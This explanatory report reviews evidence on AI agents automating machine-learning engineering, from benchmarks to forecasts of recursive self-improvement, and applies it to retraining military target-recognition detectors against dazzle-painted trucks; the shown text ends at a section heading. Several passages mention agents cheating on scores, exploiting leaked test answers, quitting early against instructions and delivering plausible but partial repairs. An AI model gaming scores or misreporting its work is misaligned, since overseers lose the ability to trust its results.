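# Evidence on AI agents doing machine-learning engineering end to end, and its bearing on military retraining

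## The steps of machine-learning engineering and what end-to-end automation means

Machine-learning engineering is the work of building programs that learn a task from examples, putting them into use and keeping them working. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules that turn an input into an output. A machine-learning engineer instead collects inputs paired with the right outputs and runs a training procedure, which adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the examples reasonably well. The model can then handle new inputs. Spam filters and speech recognition work this way, as does much automatic target recognition (ATR), the software that finds and classifies military objects in sensor data.

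In the past few years, agents have taken over some of this work from people. An agent is a language model that works in a loop until it finishes a task. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a test of how well agents do machine-learning research on a single graphics card, describes the loop as observing the context, choosing an action such as editing a file or running a command, observing the result, and repeating. The scaffold is the software around the language model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure to follow. A language model by itself only produces text, so the scaffold runs that text as code and returns any error message to the model.

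An agent does machine-learning engineering end to end if it carries out every step from raw data to a working, monitored model, without a human engineer doing any of them. People who use the phrase "end to end" often leave out some of these steps.

### The job, step by step

Two studies describe the job as it was before agents could do much of it. *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, Begel and colleagues, 2019) sets out a nine-stage workflow common at Microsoft and draws on 14 interviews and 551 survey responses there. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 18 engineers who keep models running in banking, advertising, autonomous vehicles and other fields. Suppose these engineers have to build an image detector that finds military trucks in drone video.

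The steps begin with choosing a goal and a way to measure it. For a truck detector, two measures matter: recall, the share of real trucks that it finds, and precision, the share of its alarms that are trucks. Lowering the threshold at which the detector reports a truck raises recall but usually lowers precision, so someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one truck, which is hardly a coding question. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that the first task on every new project is to find out which metric the customers care about.

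Teams next look for existing datasets or collect their own, and often do both. They may fine-tune a model that already recognises everyday objects, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Amershi and colleagues give the example of turning a general object detector into a pedestrian detector. Each new image also needs a label, here a box around every truck and the name of its type. Some models' labels take almost no extra work because they record what users do, such as whether a person clicked on an advertisement. Drone footage of trucks comes with no such record, so people have to label it, and they disagree. At one company in the interview study, junior analysts' labels frequently conflicted and the organisation did not know how to reconcile them.

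The data pipeline is the code that reads the raw files, throws out corrupt ones, converts the rest into the form the model takes, and repeats all this whenever new data arrive. Usually one version runs during training and another in live use, and both must process the data the same way. If the training code adjusts brightness one way and the software on the drone does it another way, the detector gets worse in the field and no error message appears. Engineers call this train/serve skew. *MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on production software, lists it among the realistic failures that a correct change must avoid.

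Then the engineers train, debug and tune. A training run can take hours or days, and it can run out of memory, or the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) can shoot upwards. Bugs that cause no visible failure are worse. An autonomous-vehicle manager in the interview study described colleagues who load data in parallel and forget to give each process its own random seed; the code runs, but the model later performs below expectation. Tuning means choosing the hyperparameters, the settings that are not learned during training, such as the size of the model or of each adjustment training makes to it. The engineer trains several versions and compares them on the validation data, a set of labelled examples reserved for the purpose. One full pass through this work is slow even at a rich company. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) reports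 that at Meta, which owns Facebook, it takes weeks to go from an idea to a written proposal for a single advertising model.

The final check uses a held-out test set of labelled examples, which the engineers keep out of training and use to measure how well the model does on new cases. It works only if the examples are new. Neighbouring frames from one drone video are nearly identical, so putting some in training and others in the test is a form of leakage, in which test answers reach the model or the agent and the score overstates real performance. Many of the engineers in the interview study also kept adding live failures to their test sets, because a fixed set measures performance only under the conditions that existed when it was collected.

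Engineers then deploy the model, generally in stages. A new model may first run in "shadow mode", where it makes predictions on live data without showing them to users, then serve a small share of users, then everyone. For some models, engineers need approvals from across the organisation. An advertising manager told Shankar and colleagues that the whole staged process could take several months.

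After that, somebody has to monitor the model and retrain it when its performance drops. MLOps is the work and tools that keep models deployed, monitored and updated. The interviewees' companies retrained anywhere from hourly to every few months, and no interviewee reported a scientific procedure for choosing the interval. One engineer's team, at the hourly end, started each run when the last one finished. Five of the 18 interviewees described organisations that could not retrain without freshly labelled data.

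### When the opponent repaints its trucks

A model that nobody has changed can still fail if the data it receives in use differs from the data it was trained on. This difference is called distribution shift. It happens in retail when customers' tastes change, and in war an opponent can cause it on purpose.

*Zebra Trucks* (Chapple, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, June 2026) describes Russian military vehicles in Ukraine painted with vivid patterns that could hide them from AI-assisted drones. *Russian Trucks Get Dazzle Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, from the defence news site TWZ, identifies at least two designs on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, straight zebra stripes and a swirling, leaflike pattern, both painted in white over dark green and across the wheels and tyres. In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of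 Texas explains that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", so that they no longer resemble the images in the training data. He expects any one pattern to work only briefly, because engineers can retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles, but the opponent can then change the paint again.

How well the paint works is uncertain. According to a comment reproduced in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, the effect depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, and on whether the drone also carries a thermal camera. Thermal images record heat, so stripes that are vivid in daylight may hardly show in them. To use the case as an example anyway, suppose the paint does work and the truck detector begins to miss striped trucks. The following has to happen before a corrected model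 is in use.

| Step | What it involves here | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | Compare the detector's reports with what was really on the road | Partly engineering (the monitoring code); partly reports from the field |
| Set the goal | Decide which patterns matter and how many false alarms are tolerable | Command decision, with engineering advice |
| Gather images | Film striped trucks from several angles and in different light | Collection: flights, sensors, access |
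| Label them | Mark each truck and its type | Judgement by people who know the vehicles; software can suggest labels |
| Update the pipeline | Load the new images, mix them with the old, set some aside for testing | Engineering |
| Fine-tune, debug, tune | Train candidate models, fix failed runs, compare settings | Engineering |
| Test | Measure recall and precision on striped trucks, plain trucks and civilian vehicles | Engineering, against a pass mark that others set |
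| Approve | Accept the remaining risk and authorise use | Authority |
| Deploy | Fit the model to the drone's computer and install it across the fleet | Engineering, plus physical or network access to the drones |
| Monitor | Watch for new misses, including those from the next coat of paint | Engineering and field reports |

The retraining cycle is the time from noticing that a fielded model fails to having a corrected one in use. An agent can shorten only the engineering part of it. If a hypothetical ten-day cycle consisted of eight days of collection, labelling and approval and two days of engineering, an agent that did the engineering instantly would cut the cycle to eight days. If the proportions were reversed, it would cut the cycle to two days. Commercial experience can show which case is closer to the truth for commercial retraining, but not for military retraining.

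Whether an agent can do all the engineering matters for more than speed. If retraining needs skilled engineers, a force can keep current only as many detectors as its engineers can maintain, and those engineers can refuse to do the work. Staff numbers were already a limit at the companies that Shankar and colleagues studied. Several kept an engineer on call for each live model, and their queues of bugs were often longer than the staff could clear. An agent that did all the engineering would ease both limits, although people would still do the collecting, labelling and approving.

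### Automated tuning and agents that write code

Engineers had automated part of their job well before language models could program. AutoML (automated machine learning) tools such as Auto-sklearn and AutoGluon choose a model's settings by systematic search. A person first specifies which settings the tool may vary and which values it may try, such as a learning rate between two bounds and a network of 10, 20 or 50 layers. The tool then trains models with different combinations of these values and looks for the combination with the lowest error on the validation data. Good tools use the results so far to estimate how the error varies with the settings, and choose the next combination where an improvement seems likely, so they don't have to try them all.

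But the tool searches only within Λ. *RecHarness* (2026), a paper on agents that improve recommender systems, names changes outside any such list, including redesigning the loss function and swapping the blocks that make up a network. In the truck case, an engineer might write a routine that draws artificial stripes on old photographs of plain trucks to supplement a small supply of new images. AutoML could tune the width of the stripes once the routine existed and somebody had listed the width as a setting, but it would not come up with the routine itself.

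An agent can edit the program itself. *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026), a paper on making automated experiments cheaper, describes this as making the search space mutable. When a run crashes, an agent can also read the log, change the faulty line and start again, whereas a tuning tool typically marks the trial as failed and moves on. Gao and colleagues add that AutoML optimises a single number, while their agent has to find a change that improves accuracy, fits Meta's infrastructure, passes a test of statistical significance and is good enough to launch.

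This freedom has a drawback. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) argues that a language model searches badly on its own because it tries one edit at a time, accepts edits greedily and builds no estimate of how the score responds to changes. The paper proposes combining the two methods. An agent writes several alternative versions of each part of the program, such as the part that updates the model during training. These versions make up much of the search space Λ, and a standard tuner searches them together with the numerical settings.

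### Who does what: three arrangements

The same agent can sit in quite different working arrangements, and a claim about "automation" means little until one knows which arrangement it describes.

In the most familiar arrangement, the agent assists an engineer, drafting a configuration file or explaining a log when asked. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) calls such tools "reactive, task-scoped and session-bound". The engineer still decides what to do next, supplies the context again each time and deals with the failures, so the work stops without the engineer.

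In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, people set goals and review results while the agent carries out the steps. Meta's example is REA, which proposes a plan, estimates the computing cost and gets an engineer's agreement. Over days or weeks, it then launches training jobs, shuts down while they run, restarts when they finish and handles routine failures alone. The later Meta system that Gao and colleagues describe stops at the end of each stage so that an engineer can approve, amend or end the session. They call this "human-in-the-loop", a term that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves for arrangements in which people review and approve actions before the system executes them. Meta's engineers approve plans in advance, but the agent acts without asking between checkpoints, so "on the loop" fits better. Both systems still need someone who can judge whether a plan is good.

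With no engineer involved, a person who cannot program hands over a task and gets back a model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MLZero*, present an Amazon system that comes close to this and advertise it as working with "zero human intervention". Its agents inspect a folder of files, work out the task, pick a software library, then write and run code. They analyse any errors and try again until the code succeeds or the attempts run out. In the experiments, nobody could step in between attempts. For ordinary supervised tasks, though, the folder already contains labelled training data and a short description of the task, and the system outputs a set of predictions with the code and logs. In the truck case, MLZero would start after the data had been labelled and finish before anyone had approved or installed anything.

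Most tests of agents cover about the same steps. Tran and colleagues compared the stages covered by five earlier benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for measuring AI systems). All five include model evaluation and at least part of training. None includes model serving, the step at which a model starts to answer live requests, and only one covers part of monitoring. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore evidence about the steps in the middle rows of the table, from the pipeline to the test, and a benchmark described as "end to end" usually covers only those steps.

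## Three views on whether agents can replace machine-learning engineers

Researchers who accept the same test results still disagree about whether agents can replace machine-learning engineers. Some expect the whole cycle of training, testing and correcting models to run by itself within a few years. Engineers at Meta, whose agents already run experiments for weeks, expect people to keep choosing the goals and approving the results. MLOps-Bench, a paper from the software company Oracle, argues that agents are still too unreliable for systems in live use. None of this work is about armed forces, so any conclusion about a force retraining its own models is an inference from these arguments.

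### The loop will soon run without engineers

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, changed his mind in the autumn of 2026 about how soon superintelligence would arrive, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Earlier in the year he would probably have said it was "at least the better part of a decade" away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected it by 2030, and expected AIs as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had reached a similar view in May. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) wrote that AI research "will be end-to-end automated" and called this a reluctant view because the implications were so large.

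Patel starts from AI's progress in mathematics, where in about three years it went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open questions. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AIs have shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields of enquiry. Patel replies that they solved the problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Grinding through random conjectures is worth little to mathematicians because they want to understand things, whereas AI companies want a training method that works better and care much less about the theory behind it. An agent could find such a method by persistently combining known ideas. As evidence that this has begun, Patel cites the evaluation organisation METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and attributed most of the recent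 acceleration there to the company's use of AI.

But grinding works only if the agent can tell when an attempt has succeeded. One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that defining a measure of success is most of the job. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text kept out of its training, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that a method developed for one measure often helps on others. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was first developed for translation and later proved good at generating images.

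Developers can also train agents to do this work. In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected hundreds of records of agents training a model, from the first plan to the final evaluation. For each decision, a language model judged whether the agent had read the evidence correctly, chosen a sensible action and carried it out properly. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the records so that it learned only from the decisions judged good, with the bad ones still visible as context. The model became better at training other models and outperformed a version that had learned from every decision.

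In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) turned datasets from published research papers into practice tasks and recorded stronger models working on them. They discarded attempts that showed bad habits, such as trying one recipe after another without looking at what the trained model got wrong. They then fine-tuned a fairly small model on the remaining attempts, and it did about as well as some much larger models at post-training, which turns a raw language model into one that does a chosen task. On this view, agents' present weaknesses can be trained away, so today's failures are weak evidence of what agents will be able to do next year.

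People still have a role in both papers. Zheng and colleagues describe fully automated training as work towards "human-specified goals". Shuzheng Gao and colleagues say they have not closed the loop, because their agents improved other, smaller models rather than training their own successors.

If this view is right, data and computing power, rather than engineering staff, would limit how many detectors a force can keep current. The force might not need a commercial provider either, because the RSI-Dojo agents started from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That matters if the force cannot send its imagery to an outside company.

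Patel and Clark are forecasting AI research, though, which means finding better training methods. Retraining a truck detector mostly applies existing methods, so it should be easier. But it may be harder in another respect, because Patel's argument depends on having a good measure of success, and after an opponent repaints its trucks, the force has none until somebody has photographed and labelled them.

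### Agents run the experiments and people direct them

Meta presents the human-on-the-loop arrangement for its advertising agents as a new paradigm, in which people keep the "strategic decisions and final approvals". Li, Liang and Raj (2026), who built the company's search-ranking agents, state more firmly in *MLE Agents* that such agents "do not replace ML engineers". In their account, the engineer becomes a "research director" who sets the objective, works out why the agent is failing and decides what to deploy, instead of writing and running each experiment. They think this takes more knowledge of the field than the old job did.

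Their best argument is that an agent improves whatever score people give it, and that score only stands in for what the company wants. In an early version of the search system, the score gave too much credit for results that were trivial to predict, so raising it did not reliably improve results for real users. Engineers diagnosed the problem and changed the score. This argument is Wu's objection to Patel, with the added point that finding and fixing such problems is an engineer's job.

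Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, made a more general case in a Substack note in September 2026. He expects that people can hand AI any work they understand well enough to specify as a task. That leaves people the work between the tasks, which he calls "hard to formalize but still essential". He cites software engineering, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. Narayanan's own research found limits in agents' creativity and judgement, but his argument does not rely on them because they might soon disappear. He also welcomes the human bottleneck, since it keeps people in control.

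The evidence from Meta shows that the arrangement works, but not that the people in it are indispensable. Li and colleagues designed their system so that engineers kept responsibility for the objective and the final review, and they report no comparison with a system that ran without engineers. They also say that the design of the loop around the language model mattered a great deal, and that a stronger model alone is not enough. That would count against the expectation that each new model generation brings full automation closer. But they did not test other models, and they admit that they cannot say whether the loop's design or the model matters more.

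A force that accepted this view would keep a small group of engineers and give each of them many more detectors to look after. It could not hand the agent to a unit with no specialist, because someone who knows both machine learning and the opponent's vehicles has to notice when a detector's score stops matching what drone crews see. The force would depend on fewer willing engineers, but a handful of resignations could stop the work. Results that an agent finishes overnight may also have to wait until morning for someone to read them.

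### Production systems still need engineers

Tran and colleagues conclude that current agents "remain far from reliable production-level automation" because the parts of a live machine-learning system depend on one another. A change in the format of incoming data can break the code that prepares the model's inputs. Repairing that code can require retraining, which can invalidate the model's old pass marks. In their tests, agents often produced a plausible change that did only part of what was requested. A partial repair can be worse than none if people believe the fault is gone, whereas a mediocre model still earns a score in a competition. They warn that even success on their benchmark does not make an agent ready to work without human review.

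*Trains but Doesn't Learn* (2026) tests whether agents can deliver a post-trained model as an engineer would for a client. It attributes much of the difficulty to judgement, since the agent must work out what an ambiguous request means, review the cost and hand over the result properly. These steps can fail silently, with no error to show that something is wrong. Two engineers who worked through the same scenarios with a coding assistant also had silent failures, though fewer than the cheaper agents on ambiguous requests. The sample is tiny, but the result is a problem for both Meta's position and Patel's, because it suggests that a person in the loop will miss some of the failures.

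The evidence for this view goes out of date quickly. The strongest agent that Tran and colleagues tested used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6, so newer agents are probably better than these results suggest. But they also point out that their tasks may be more explicit and self-contained than real requests, so real systems are probably harder to work on than the benchmark. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

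Slower forecasts of AI progress lend this view some support, though they answer a different question. The best-known recent one comes from Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who discussed it with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, whereas Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate their research in 2027.

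They differ mainly over the possibility of what researchers call a software-only singularity. In this scenario, better AIs would learn to use the same computers and roughly the same data more efficiently, which would produce still better AIs, until the cycle fitted perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify much confidence. Kokotajlo expects limitations such as AI's need for large amounts of data to "melt away" once progress accelerates. That would greatly help a force that had only a few photographs of a new paint scheme with which to retrain its models.

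Erdil's 2040 forecast is for full automation, not for automatic retraining of detectors. He expects that by 2027 AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Even his slow forecast for full automation has shortened considerably in about a year and a half. In a 2025 interview, Patel asked him why the full automation of remote work should take another 30 years. The comparison is rough because the two forecasts may not answer the same question.

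A force that took the Oracle researchers' view would keep its engineering staff and have a person check every change an agent made. It might let an agent train a new model for striped trucks, but engineers would fit that model into the software already on the drones. Dismissing the engineers too early would do more harm than keeping them too long, because the force might discover its mistake only when a detector failed in use, with nobody left to repair it. Keeping them too long would mean paying their salaries and losing some days in each retraining cycle, and the delay would do serious harm only if the opponent changed its equipment quickly.

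### Where they disagree

Holders of all three views accept that agents can run experiments, and the developers who train agents to train models still expect people to set the goals. The three views differ on six points.

1. How good is an agent's model when people provide the data and the score? Zheng and colleagues expect training on past experiments to keep raising the quality. If it levels off below what specialists achieve, a force will still want specialists for its most important detectors.

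2. Can an agent start from nothing, without code or data? Patel thinks that data is less of an obstacle than critics suppose. A study he commissioned found that the data behind language models had improved mainly through better filtering and better artificial examples, which machine-learning researchers can produce without being experts in the subject. Whether this holds for photographs of military vehicles is another matter.

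3. Can an agent repair a system that is already in use? Tran and colleagues have the most direct evidence on this. An agent that builds well and repairs badly might still be useful to a force that can afford to replace a whole pipeline, but a pipeline tied into a drone's other software is hard to replace.

4. Can people trust the scores that agents report? Patel's case needs measures that agents can't cheat. Shuzheng Gao and colleagues had to remove attempts in which they detected cheating from their own training data. If an engineer must check every result, agents save less labour than their speed suggests.

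5. How much do people still do in company deployments, and why? Engineers may keep the objective and the final approval because agents handle them badly, or because the company does not want to give them up. Only the first reason would stop a force from doing without engineers.

6. Do conditions in the field resemble the tests? Success with advertising models may not carry over to a contest with an opponent who changes its trucks on purpose.

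## Training a model when the data and the score are given

Most tests of agents begin after people have collected and labelled the data and chosen how to score the model. The agent then has to train a model that scores as well as possible. Agents have become very good at this, though less so on hard image tasks. Much of the evidence comes from old competitions in which people competed against each other.

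### Seventy-five past competitions

Kaggle is a website where companies and researchers post a dataset and a prediction problem, and people compete to build the best model. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) turned 75 finished Kaggle competitions into a benchmark for agents called *MLE-bench*. The problems range from recognising plant diseases in photographs to grading essays and predicting volcanic eruptions.

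In each competition, the agent gets a description of the problem, a set of examples with the right answers, and a test set without them. It has 24 hours on a computer with one 24 GB graphics card to write code, train models and submit a file of predictions. A tool checks whether the file has the right format but gives no score. The agent may not label the test examples from its own knowledge or look up other people's solutions. Kaggle often keeps the real test answers secret, so in those cases Chan and colleagues built a new test set from the original training data, usually by holding back a tenth of it.

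A program then scores the predictions and works out where they would have placed on the human leaderboard. Kaggle's medal cutoffs depend on the number of teams. In a contest of 1,500 teams, the top 150 (10%) earn at least bronze, the top 75 earn at least silver, and the top 13 earn gold (ten, plus one for every 500 teams). In small contests, a larger share of teams earn medals, so 32nd place out of 80 is enough for bronze. The medal rate is the share of attempts that would have earned at least a bronze medal.

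The comparison with people is rough. Human contestants often had weeks or months, but agents can use methods invented after the older competitions, some of which ran in 2012 and 2013. The standard is still high, since by 2024 only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions.

Medals also make small differences look large. *AIRA_2* (2026) therefore also reports a percentile rank, 100 × (N − R)/(N − 1), for an entry that places R-th out of N. In the contest of 1,500 teams, 150th place has a percentile rank of 90.06 and 151st has 89.99, but only 150th earns a medal. *MLE-World* (2026) describes an extreme case, a competition to spot cacti in aerial photographs, where 150 teams have a perfect score of 1.0 and an entry that scores 0.99996 earns no medal. In the same study, one agent won twice as many golds as another but ranked about ten percentile points lower on average.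 A gap of a few points between two medal rates therefore means little.

### Medal rates since 2024

In October 2024, the best combination that Chan and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o1-preview in a scaffold called AIDE, earned medals in 16.9% of attempts. By February 2026, the best entries without known leakage on the benchmark's public leaderboard had reached 61.3%. One of them, MLEvolve, took only 12 hours per competition. Another entry, Disarray, reached 77.8%, but its developers noted that it had used test answers leaked in the files of a few competitions.

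The leader without known leakage was soon overtaken. In August, *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, reported 70.2%, averaged over three runs. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported 70.7% in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48 hours, with one run at each length. Its agent also beat the median human entry in 84% of the competitions.

*Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure, 60 medals in 75 competitions (80.0%), from a single pass through the benchmark. An external program scores every attempt Praxist makes, and later attempts build on the results, so the figure is comparable with the others only if that program never used the test answers.

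Chan and colleagues also sorted the competitions by difficulty. They called a competition easy if an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting training time, and hard if it would take more than ten.

| Date | Scaffold and language model | Easy (22 tasks) | Medium (38) | Hard (15) | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE, o1-preview | 34% | 9% | 10% | 17% |
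| February 2026 | MLEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 58% | 42% | 61% |
| February 2026 | Disarray, several models (used leaked answers) | 91% | 73% | 71% | 78% |
| August 2026 | ScienceFlow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80% | 75% | 44% | 70% |

Excluding Disarray, nearly all the progress between February and August was on medium tasks. Five different systems have scored exactly 80.3% on the easy tasks, but this is not a fixed ceiling, since *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports medals in 86.4% of them (19 of 22) with GPT-5.5. On the hard tasks, none of the systems that *ScienceFlow* lists for comparison earned medals in more than 47% of attempts.

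Retraining a detector to recognise striped trucks is probably an easy or medium task in this sense, because the force already has a working model and engineers know the standard method. It would not take long either. ScienceFlow earned a medal in at least one run on 35 of the 75 tasks within four hours, and on 54 by the end of the day.

### Draft, run, keep the best

AIDE, the scaffold behind the 2024 result, searches through possible programs. Chen and colleagues describe it as keeping a tree of programs, which it extends by drafting, debugging and improving. A run goes roughly like this:

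1. The language model drafts several complete programs. Each one loads the data, trains a model and makes predictions.
2. The scaffold runs each program and measures its score on the validation data.
3. If a program crashes, the language model tries to repair it.
4. The scaffold picks a promising program and asks the language model to improve it, for example by changing the type of network. The new version becomes a branch of the old one.
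5. When the time runs out, the scaffold hands in the predictions of the best program it has found.

Part of the scaffold's job is to keep the language model working. In the tests by Chan and colleagues, two general-purpose scaffolds sometimes stopped within minutes, although the instructions were to use the full 24 hours. With GPT-4o, they earned medals in 4.4% and 0.8% of attempts, compared with 8.7% for AIDE using the same model.

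Newer scaffolds are also better at abandoning a bad idea. In one competition, ScienceFlow had to tell ships from icebergs in satellite radar images. It began with convolutional neural networks, a standard type of network for images, and reduced the validation loss to 0.110 and then 0.1025. When more networks of the same kind brought no improvement, it went back to an earlier saved version and trained decision-tree models on the features the networks had extracted. A later branch failed too, so it went back again, and it finished with a loss of 0.0597. When the developers switched off the component that decides when to go back and where to go next, the medal rate on the easy tasks fell from 80% to 67%.

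AIRA-dojo, a 2025 framework, lets researchers separately vary two choices that AIDE makes together: which program to work on next, and what kind of change to make to it. For instance, they can compare a greedy search, which always builds on the best program so far, with a tree search that also explores weaker ones, while keeping the kinds of change the same. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six agents' strategies on 18 research tasks and found that a simple greedy search nearly matched the best tree search, with both well ahead of the rest. Greedy search tended to do better when improvements were easy to find, and broader search when they were rare.

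The agent's preparation before the search may matter more. Pro² Agent first measures the data and the hardware to find out what is likely to limit the score, then looks for published methods that address those problems. It tests one change at a time so it can tell which change caused an improvement. Chen and colleagues compared it on the easy tasks with a plain coding loop that used the same language models, tools and time. The first complete solution earned a medal in 12% of attempts with the plain loop and 58% with Pro² Agent. A variant that looked up relevant methods without first diagnosing the problem managed 29%. After five versions of the solution, the plain loop had reached 30% and Pro² Agent 67%. This is good evidence that the procedure helps, since little else differed.

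### Is it the scaffold or the language model?

Meta's search-ranking engineers could not say whether the design of the loop or the language model mattered more. On the hard Kaggle tasks, the loop mattered more, at least for models one generation apart. *MARS* (2026) ran AIDE three times on each of the 15 tasks with two Google models. AIDE earned seven medals in 45 attempts with Gemini 2.5 Pro and eight with the newer Gemini 3 Pro. MARS's own scaffold earned 17 with Gemini 3 Pro.

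Smaller models' results also depend on the scaffold. In *MLExpert* (2026), one small model earned medals on 47.0% of the easy tasks in the researchers' own scaffold but only 36.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) also found large differences for the same model in different scaffolds. It concludes that scaffolding alone does not give a model transferable engineering skills, and that developers should train the model itself.

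However, a strong enough model may no longer need a specialised scaffold. In the Praxist study, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.8 earned 55 medals (73.3%), only five fewer than Praxist and more than any specialised system without known leakage had earned in February. But its language model cost $38,370 for the whole benchmark (about $510 per competition), compared with $3,054 for Praxist (about $41 per competition). Other systems are cheaper still. ScienceFlow typically spent less than a dollar on its language model before its first medal in a competition, excluding the cost of graphics cards.

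For a military force, the choice of scaffold probably matters more to the cost of the work than to whether it can be done. Even $510 is probably much less than the cost of flying drones over a road until they have filmed enough striped trucks.

### Could the agents have memorised the solutions?

The 75 competitions are public, and contestants have published many of the winning solutions. A language model's training data may include these solutions, so a medal may reflect recall rather than the ability to solve a new problem.

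Chan and colleagues tested in three ways whether the models' prior exposure to the competitions had raised their scores. They measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition's web page and most popular discussion posts, using the probability it gave to each successive word, and found no link between familiarity and performance. They also rewrote all 75 descriptions to hide which competition each came from, and the medal rate barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. A plagiarism detector found no medal-winning code that closely resembled the public solutions it checked.

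These tests are reassuring about GPT-4o, but it earned few medals, and a newer model may remember more. Chan and colleagues say they cannot rule out subtler effects or guarantee the same result for later models. Their agents also struggled with competitions held after 2022. Chan and colleagues point out that these are often harder, but the agents would also do worse on them if the models knew the older competitions better.

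A high medal rate could come from either of two kinds of memorisation, and only one is useful for military retraining. Memorised answers to a particular test don't help a force whose trucks appear in no Kaggle dataset. The useful kind is general knowledge, such as which type of network works well on small sets of radar images, and human engineers rely on it too.

*1GC-7RC*, from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, the German armed forces' university, makes copying harder. Its seven tasks are civilian and include modelling Shakespeare's text and predicting the temperature of electrical transformers. The agent gets a simple training program and has 40 to 120 minutes to improve it. It has no internet access, and in six of the seven tasks it must train a model from scratch. In April 2026, the researchers ran seven agents five times on each task, for a total of 245 runs.

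The agents rarely failed outright. When they did, the most common cause was saving a good model in a form the scoring program could not load. The best agent on average, Claude Opus 4.7, improved on the starting programs by about 30%, and the weakest, Qwen 3.6 Plus, by about 19%. Running more experiments did not help. Qwen launched the most training scripts, up to 36 in a single run, but all 36 used the same basic type of network. Opus 4.7 launched the fewest, tried several types and noticed early when further changes were barely helping.

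The researchers also found what they call a creativity gap. In five of the seven tasks, the winning agent led because of one unusual trick that no other agent found. Otherwise the agents mostly applied well-known recipes, and did so well. The test shows that agents can apply remembered recipes quickly, without a published solution to copy or, in most tasks, a finished model to start from, which is most of what a routine retraining job needs. Because the datasets are famous, the test does not show that agents can do without those recipes.

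### Results on images

Average medal rates combine results on images, text, sound and tables of numbers. The image tasks are closest to target recognition, and agents' results on them vary more. In 2024, o1-preview in AIDE earned medals in 18% of its attempts at image classification, which means deciding what a picture shows. No agent that Chan and colleagues tested earned a medal for object detection, which also requires locating each object, or for image segmentation, which requires marking the pixels that belong to each object.

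The ship-or-iceberg task is the closest in the benchmark to military target recognition, and ScienceFlow earned a medal on it in all three runs. The agent did this with little data, since the whole competition had only 1,604 labelled images and a fifth of them went into the new test set. Its first medal took 23 hours on average, nearly the full day.

ScienceFlow also earned a medal for detecting objects in three dimensions for self-driving cars, after less than two hours. But its average score was only about 0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The medal means the agent did well compared with people who also found the task very hard. It does not measure how many trucks the detector misses, which a commander choosing one would want to know.

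Agents remain weak at image segmentation. ScienceFlow earned no medal in any run for outlining salt deposits in seismic images, organs in medical scans or aircraft condensation trails in satellite images. It earned one for outlining structures in kidney tissue, but that competition's files are among those that leak the answers.

The choice of agent mattered a lot in the two image tasks in *1GC-7RC*. In the classification task, agents had two hours to train a model to sort small pictures into 200 categories, using 100,000 labelled examples. The starting program got 34% right. Opus 4.7 averaged 69% and Qwen 56%. The paper gives a published model's score of 63% as a rough reference point, so the better agents probably matched competent human work.

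In the segmentation task, agents could start from an existing image model, as an engineer fine-tuning a truck detector would. They had 1,464 training images and 80 minutes. The score measures how well the predicted areas overlap with the true ones, and the starting program scored 0.66. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised this to 0.83 on average, while Qwen and Kimi K2.5 averaged 0.63 and 0.60, both below the starting score. An armed force that picked a weak agent could therefore end up with a worse detector than it already had, and would need a test to catch this before installing the new model.

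Both sets of scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the scoring program used the validation data, which agents could also use to compare versions of their models. Sonnet's winning model processes each picture three times, once as it is and twice flipped, and averages the results. This raises the score but roughly triples the computing for each picture, which could make the model too slow for a drone's small computer. The agents had little reason to avoid this, since the tests didn't penalize slow models.

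### What a competition supplies

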